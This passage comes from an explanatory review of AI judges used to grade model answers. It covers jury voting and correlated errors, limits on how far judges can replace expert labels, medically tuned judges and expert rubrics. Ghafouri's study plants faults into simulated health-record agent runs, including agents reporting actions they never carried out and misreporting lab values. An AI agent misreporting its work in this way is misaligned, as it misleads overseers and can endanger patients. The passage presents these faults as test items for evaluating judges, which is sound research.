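If different judges missed different errors, a developer could combine them into a jury that fails an answer whenever either judge objects. In the example of 100 errors, the jury would miss only the 15 that both judges miss. If the judges' misses were unrelated, only 10 would overlap (40% of 25), so the extra five are a sign that the judges share some weaknesses. The jury would also raise every false alarm that either judge raises.

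Most juries use a majority vote instead. If five judges each miss 25% of errors independently, the majority vote will miss only about 10%. But if their misses have a correlation of 0.7, where 1 means that they always miss the same errors, the vote will miss about 24%, which is barely better than a single judge.

When the same model voted several times on LLMBar, Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges. Juries of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict, so mixing model families didn't eliminate the correlation. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that strong solvers tend to accept wrong answers from models in their own family, which suggests one reason for the correlation, at least among closely related models.

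Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. A debate between the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the much stronger GLM-5.1 ended with 89.7% accuracy, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone. The weaker judge may simply have adopted the stronger one's verdict, though even this is uncertain because logs of failed outputs are missing.

In medicine, juries have had mixed results:

- In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges rated answers to users showing signs of psychosis. The jury's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, and its best member scored 0.75 alone.
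- Williams and colleagues' best jury matched the clinicians on five of 11 criteria, one more than Claude alone. They had chosen the judges' weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, which probably flattered the jury. A jury with equal weights matched on only one criterion.
- *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury's scores were closer to those of expert panels than a second human panel's were, and that the jury made fewer severe errors. The second panel rescored only 30 cases.
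- The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that juries tend to have some of the highest agreement rates, including 0.90 for one that graded answers about lung cancer. These rates come from different studies with different tasks, so voting may not be what raised them.

The same review also shows how much an agreement rate depends on what counts as agreement. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

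A panel of AI judges can balance a harsh judge with a lenient one, but it can't catch an error that every judge misses. All four judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* were too lenient, so their average score would have been too lenient as well. In Rwanda, the average kappa was 0.53 between two judges, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. The judges' agreement with one another is therefore poor evidence that they agree with clinicians.

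*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* gives a similar reason for caution, from Thai law. Three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded 15 exam answers. They agreed closely on two of the three questions. The dispute on the other question was over essays that omit Section 1023/1. The official rules don't specify a penalty for this omission. Two examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

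Of the 26 judges, 22 gave the disputed answers an average of between 5 and 8 points. Three others averaged between the two camps, and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.33 but didn't consistently grade like the strict examiner. No judge of any size, price or developer reproduced the strict reading.

Eight of the models had also taken the exam, and their results didn't predict how they graded the disputed answers. The paper describes the trend inconsistently. It reports that models with weaker exam results sided more with the generous examiners, but also suggests that greater capability moves judges further from the strict examiner. With only eight models, the safest conclusion is that there was no clear trend.

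The paper attributes the pattern to how benchmark developers select judges. They usually choose the judge that agrees best with a panel of experts, which favours judges that share the majority's view. That could explain why published benchmarks leave out the minority view, but not why nearly all of these 26 models agreed with the majority in the first place. If the strict examiner were right, adding more judges to the panel would only make the wrong grade look more certain.

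### How many expert labels a judge can save

Because judges share errors, developers still need experts to check the judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of expert labels needed to estimate that model's accuracy.

The method they analysed has the judge grade a large number of answers and experts grade a small sample of them. The sample reveals how far the judge's scores are off on average, and the developer adds that correction:

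estimated accuracy = judge's average score + average of (expert score − judge's score) on the sample

The more strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the experts', the less the correction varies and the fewer expert labels the developer needs. At best, the share of labels saved equals the square of this correlation. Dorner and colleagues showed that no other unbiased method using the same data can do better.

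Counting a weak judge's mistakes shows why it saves so little. The judge's wrong verdicts are its misses plus its false alarms, and the model's wrong answers are the judge's misses plus the errors it catches. If the judge is wrong at least as often as the model, it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches errors. An answer it marks wrong is therefore no more likely to be wrong than right.

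Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A judge catches 45 of the 100 errors and raises 45 false alarms, so it is also right 900 times. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts' is 0.18, so a developer who would otherwise need 500 expert labels still needs about 410. If the judge instead caught all 100 errors and raised 100 false alarms, it would save 44% of the labels. A judge that is only as accurate as the model can save close to half the labels only when the model makes very few mistakes and the judge catches them all.

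In tests on MT-Bench and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the potential saving stayed below half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge report probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. Although these models are now old, a 2026 judge that grades an equally accurate 2026 model faces the same limit, because the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades.

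The maximum saving is larger when the judge is more accurate than the model it grades, and rises to three-quarters if the judge makes half as many mistakes. A judge could be more accurate because it is a stronger model, because checking an answer is easier than producing one, or because the judge has a source that the graded model lacked. For example, a judge with dabigatran's label might well be right more often than the chatbot that recommended the drug.

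Dorner and colleagues also show how shared errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A gets those 80 right and five more, for a true score of 85, while model B gets those 80 right and ten more, for a true score of 90. The judge marks the extra correct answers as wrong and the mistakes it shares with each model as correct, so it gives model A 95 and model B 90.

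## Judges tuned to a domain or given expert rubrics

A developer can add expertise to a judge in three ways without waiting for a stronger general model. Further training on text from the field, such as medical papers, adds facts and vocabulary but no practice at grading. Training on experts' verdicts teaches the judge how strictly those experts grade, but adds few facts beyond those in the graded examples. Experts can also write a rubric for each question, which gives the judge the facts they list but doesn't help it catch errors they didn't think of.

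Training a judge on pharmacology may teach it that dabigatran is dangerous for patients with a mechanical heart valve, but the judge may still pass an answer that recommends the drug to them. If the judge is trained on cardiologists' verdicts instead, it may learn to fail any answer that recommends a dangerous drug without learning which drugs are dangerous. A rubric stating that the answer must not recommend dabigatran solves both problems, but only for the question it was written for.

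Tuned judges are still uncommon. Of the 49 studies reviewed in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, 11 fine-tuned a judge on labelled data and 27 used only GPT models as judges.

### A medical model against its general counterpart

Neda Ghafouri's *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, from November 2026, compares a medically tuned judge with a general one of the same size. Two AI agents carried out tasks in a simulated health-record system, such as checking a patient's magnesium level and ordering a supplement if it was low. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs, 56 of them scripted, and made 416 copies, each with one fault. Six open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) graded the faulty and correct versions separately. A program with fixed safety rules also checked the same runs.

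| Fault | Number | Caught by the judges, on average | Caught by the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 30% |
| Lab result ignored | 60 | 78% | 100% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 95% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% | 70% |
| Action reported but not carried out | 60 | 80% | 100% |
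| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 0% |

The judges needed the clinical evidence to do this well. They flagged 39% of the correct runs when they saw the agent's actions but not the record system's responses, and 7% when they saw both. Seeing the responses also raised discrimination, the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their correct versions it flags, by 0.39.

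Giving judges the agent's reasoning didn't improve discrimination overall, and lowered it by 0.18 for misreported values. The reasoning in those runs could repeat the false value, which may have made that value look better supported. Ghafouri also reviewed 40 passing verdicts, and in nine of them the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway.

The judges differed as follows when they saw the full run, including the reasoning:

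| Judge | Discrimination | Faults caught | False alarms | Tenfold overdoses missed (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 85% | 3% | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.81 | 89% | 5% | 0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.77 | 96% | 14% | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.73 | 78% | 3% | 4 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.69 | 71% | 1% | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.67 | 87% | 13% | 0 |

MedGemma, the medically tuned version of Gemma 3, did worse than the original and was the only judge to miss any of the potentially dangerous overdoses.

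### Tuning, size or skill at judging

MedGemma and Gemma both have 27 billion parameters, so size can't explain MedGemma's result. Leniency can't fully explain it either, because MedGemma's confidence ratings also separated faulty runs from correct ones less well (an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for Gemma). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in discrimination runs from 0.02 to 0.14 in Gemma's favour, so MedGemma was probably worse on these tasks, though perhaps only slightly.

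The overdoses are limited evidence. All nine involved potassium or magnesium, so MedGemma's four misses could come from a single weakness. Missing knowledge is also an unlikely cause, because Gemma caught all nine and medical training probably didn't erase its knowledge of potassium. The training may instead have made the model worse at following grading instructions or checking a run step by step. Asking MedGemma for the correct doses or adding them to its prompt would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Ghafouri did neither.

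The same two models ranked in the opposite order in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025), which had judges rate the risk posed by errors in 840 medical texts that physicians had also rated. MedGemma's F1 score was 0.482 and Gemma's was 0.459. MedGemma's lead was largest on answers to questions about medication (0.462 against 0.398), where the judge had no source document and had to rely on its own knowledge. On Spanish translations of hospital notes, where the original was in the prompt, MedGemma scored slightly lower than Gemma.

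We would expect that pattern if medical training adds facts but doesn't improve grading skill. The training would help when the judge has to supply the fact, but do little when the fact is already in the patient's record. But the difference may be chance, because there were only 135 medication answers.

Models trained to answer medical questions can be poor judges. In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two answers to each of 1,026 questions about medical images, and compared their choices with those of three general practitioners. Medical models such as HuatuoGPT-Vision did little or no better than chance, while Qwen2.5-VL, a small general model, agreed with the doctors 65% of the time. Fine-tuning models on examples of judging made them substantially better judges, apparently because they had lacked practice at the task.

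AI judges may assess legal work better if they have seen more legal text of the relevant kind. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) had models rate the sentencing factors that an AI system had extracted from 200 Chinese court cases. Qwen3-32B's ratings followed those of three legal experts more closely than GPT-4o's did. The researchers suggest this is because GPT-4o had seen less Chinese legal text. But the system that extracted the factors was also a Qwen model, so Qwen3-32B may have favoured output from a related model.

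### Training on expert verdicts

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* describes PrecepTron, a version of Qwen3-32B that Thomas Buckley and colleagues trained on physicians' scores. They used only 2 to 46 cases per task for training and tested the judge on other cases. Training raised its agreement with physicians on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On difficult diagnoses from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, agreement rose from 82% to 92%, matching the agreement between physicians and exceeding GPT-5's 87%. On the Landmark Diagnostic Cases, a 19-point test of diagnostic reasoning, it rose from 46% to 61%, well above GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but below the untuned Gemini 3.1 Pro.

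For the diagnostic reasoning test, PrecepTron was trained on 93 responses to just two cases, with the physicians' scores but not their reasons. These examples can't have taught the judge the medicine it needed for the other cases, so it probably learned how these physicians applied the rubric. At least 15 points of the original disagreement therefore had little to do with missing medical facts.

Putting scored examples in the prompt worked less well than training. With five examples, the untuned model's agreement on one task fell from 76% to 67%. An automatic search for a better prompt lowered agreement on another task from 72% to 63%.

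Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a judge misses fewer errors. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point on a five-point scale, or within 10% on the other tasks, so a judge could overlook an error that should have lowered the score by one point and still agree. On emergency-room cases, PrecepTron's accuracy rose but its kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60.

A tuned judge can also learn to give whatever score is most common. When Buckley and colleagues stopped repeating the rarer scores in the training data, PrecepTron's kappa on one task fell from 0.72 to 0.51, while its accuracy hardly changed. If most training answers are good, a judge that defaults to the most common score will become lenient and miss errors.

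The tests also covered only rubrics that PrecepTron had been trained on. Buckley and colleagues trained a separate set of added weights for each one, so the results don't show how PrecepTron would grade under a new rubric or in another specialty. PrecepTron also copies the standards of the physicians who trained it, including their mistakes. This matters most where experts disagree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists showed only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's objections were meaningful. A judge trained on one urologist's verdicts might miss errors that another considers serious.

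### Training on planted errors

Expert verdicts are expensive, so Aali and colleagues trained judges without them. GPT-4o wrote medical texts with errors at four levels of severity, then rated the severity of its own errors. The researchers kept the examples where its rating closely matched the level they had asked for, and used them to train five models. They used physicians' labels only for the test. Here is how often each judge passed an unsafe text or rejected a safe one:

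| Judge | Misses before training | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 8% | 4% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 21% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 14% | 16% | 36% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 15% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 21% | 14% | 9% |

The average F1 score for this safety decision rose from 66% to 83%, but most of that gain came from Llama 3.2 3B, which had passed nearly every text before training. Without that model, the average rose only from 79% to 83%. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, raised fewer false alarms after training but missed slightly more unsafe texts.

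Qwen3 4B improved more when it learned from a stronger model's examples. Its F1 score for the four severity levels rose only from 42.8% to 43.3% with its own examples, but reached 52.7% with GPT-4o's. That is above the 48.2% scored by the untuned MedGemma, which is almost seven times larger. GPT-4o's examples could have taught Qwen3 4B facts, GPT-4o's standard of severity, or both. Qwen3 4B could also learn to miss the same errors that GPT-4o misses.

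Three of the six test tasks didn't appear in the training data. Qwen3 4B improved on two of them, simplifying radiology reports and translating hospital notes, but got worse on the third, summarizing conversations between doctors and patients. The training can therefore carry over to new tasks, but the researchers used the same severity instructions to produce errors for training and testing, so the results don't show that it helps with new kinds of error.

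### What an expert rubric adds

*GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics on answers to Greek bar exam questions. In one question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with acid from a mislabelled bottle. In the reference answer, the assistant is liable for negligence under one article of the Civil Code, and the dermatologist is liable as the employer under another. To make the rubric, lawyers highlighted the parts of the reference answer that covered the facts, the cited articles and the analysis. Within these, they marked the words an answer had to cover to be correct.

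Two lawyers graded five models' answers to 87 questions, and seven AI judges graded the same answers with and without the rubric. The table shows how closely each judge's ranking of the models matched the lawyers'. The measure, soft pairwise accuracy, also counts how clearly one model beats another, and 1 is a perfect match. The two lawyers scored 0.85 against each other.

| Judge | Without rubric | With rubric | Change |
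|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 | 0.86 | +0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.86 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.79 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 |
| Llama-Krikri-8B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.82 | 0.75 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.54 | 0.37 | −0.17 |

Both prompts contained the full reference answer, so the rubric added no legal facts and only identified which parts mattered. GPT-4.1-mini's large gain must therefore have come from using the reference answer better, which GPT-4o failed to do when it graded the Polish exam. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4.1-nano did worse with the rubric, perhaps because the longer instructions were hard to follow. With only five models to rank, small differences between judges mean little, and a good ranking doesn't show how many individual errors a judge caught.

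A judge with clear criteria can be about as reliable as one physician. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a Japanese version of HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians write the criteria for grading answers about health. Two physicians agreed on 76% of decisions about whether an answer met a criterion (kappa 0.51), and reviewers settled the disagreements to produce final labels. The main judge, Qwen3.8-27B, matched those labels about 85% of the time (kappa 0.70). Its higher kappa doesn't make it better than a physician, because two physicians who each matched the final labels that often would agree with each other about as often as these two did.

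Other rubrics do supply facts. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had three judges of different strength score 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions. The results depended heavily on the judge when the criteria were general, but the gap between judges narrowed when the criteria named the expected facts, as we would expect if the rubric supplied knowledge the weaker judges lacked.

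When Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from these detailed rubrics, the AUC on the hardest false answers fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. But a criterion that names a fact also directs the judge's attention to it, so some of the benefit may have come from attention rather than knowledge. The rubrics also drew on more knowledge than usual, because the model that wrote them had access to background information about the correct answers.

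### Errors the rubric's authors did not foresee

Suppose a cardiologist writes three criteria for the patient who is tired of blood tests. The answer should acknowledge the patient's frustration, explain why warfarin needs monitoring, and suggest talking to a doctor. An answer that does all three and also recommends dabigatran will get full marks, even from a judge that can identify the drug as dangerous, because no criterion covers that danger.

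Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens in three medical benchmarks. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 and had another model, which was not shown the rubric, insert one error into each. A judge then scored both versions against the benchmark's criteria. The most common result was a tie. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score.

Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet the AUC was only 0.599 on HealthBench and close to the 0.5 expected from guessing on HealthBench Professional. HealthBench has 11 criteria per question, while HealthBench Professional has about two. Two other judges also gave mostly ties on HealthBench, so the main problem was probably the rubrics rather than the judge's knowledge.

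The rubrics often covered wrong treatments and failures to send a patient to urgent care, but wrong doses and thresholds were much harder to anticipate. A criterion that states the correct dose would catch any wrong one, but its writer has to expect the answer to mention that drug.

The fixed rules in Ghafouri's study had the same weakness. They covered matters such as patient identity, lab checks and doses. They caught every skipped lab check but none of the 60 wrong codes. The judges, which could flag any kind of fault, caught 95% of the wrong codes. Together, the rules and a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of all faults.

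Adding more criteria helps judges catch errors but can also cause false alarms. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each kind of error they had planted, the judge caught 91% of the fabricated evidence and 62% of the treatment errors. It also flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly those published after its training data ended. In these cases, the rubric specified what to look for, but the judge lacked the knowledge to apply it.

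Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim with a web search. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, the search check flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flagged claims may have been wrong.

A judge that applies every criterion in a very long medical rubric will mark down many answers for omissions that practising doctors also make. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Physicians' own answers to 285 of the cases met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. All the criteria count equally, so a dangerous error may lower an answer's score no more than a missing piece of routine advice.

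Zheng and colleagues also trained a small judge, Qwen3-8B, on more than 50,000 physicians' decisions about these criteria, and tested it on answers from 11 models not included in its training data. They still chose GPT-5.1 as the main judge, partly because it hadn't been trained on the benchmark's labels.

### Criteria written by experts, lay users and models

A rubric is only as good as its criteria, so it matters who writes them. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers, lay users and GPT-4o to write criteria for three prompts in each field. They wrote some criteria after reading only the prompt, and could add more after reading three models' answers.

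| Topic | Experts | Lay users | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier breakfast cereals | Set limits for added sugar and minimums for fibre and protein | Suggest foods high in fibre | Include possible substitutes |
| Diet for Crohn's disease | Avoid high-fibre foods, lactose and processed foods | Recommend foods that won't cause flare-ups | Identify foods to eat more of or avoid |
| Maths explanations | Use terms such as "discriminant" and explain why each method works | Include diagrams and point out the student's mistakes | Contain no mathematical errors |

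The experts' criteria supply facts that a judge might lack. GPT-4o's criterion for Crohn's disease is reasonable, but only a judge that already knows which foods cause trouble can apply it. If a model writes the rubric and then grades with it, any gap in its knowledge will affect both steps. In Farrow and colleagues' tests, question-specific criteria separated original from faulty answers slightly better than general criteria did (AUC of 0.61 versus 0.54).

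Experts can overlook useful criteria, however. In the maths tasks, only GPT-4o asked for explanations that suited the student's grade level. Lay users paid more attention to layout and plain language, which help readers follow the advice but don't help a judge find a factual error. The researchers didn't have a judge grade answers with the three sets of criteria, so we don't know how many more errors the experts' criteria would catch.

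Reading the models' answers prompted the experts to add criteria. The dietitians' total rose from 22 to 26 and the teachers' from 14 to 19, while the lay users' stayed at 21 in nutrition and rose from 15 to 20 in maths. Many of the experts' additions concerned formatting, but some filled gaps in content. One dietitian asked for a cereal's allergens only after reading answers that had left them out.
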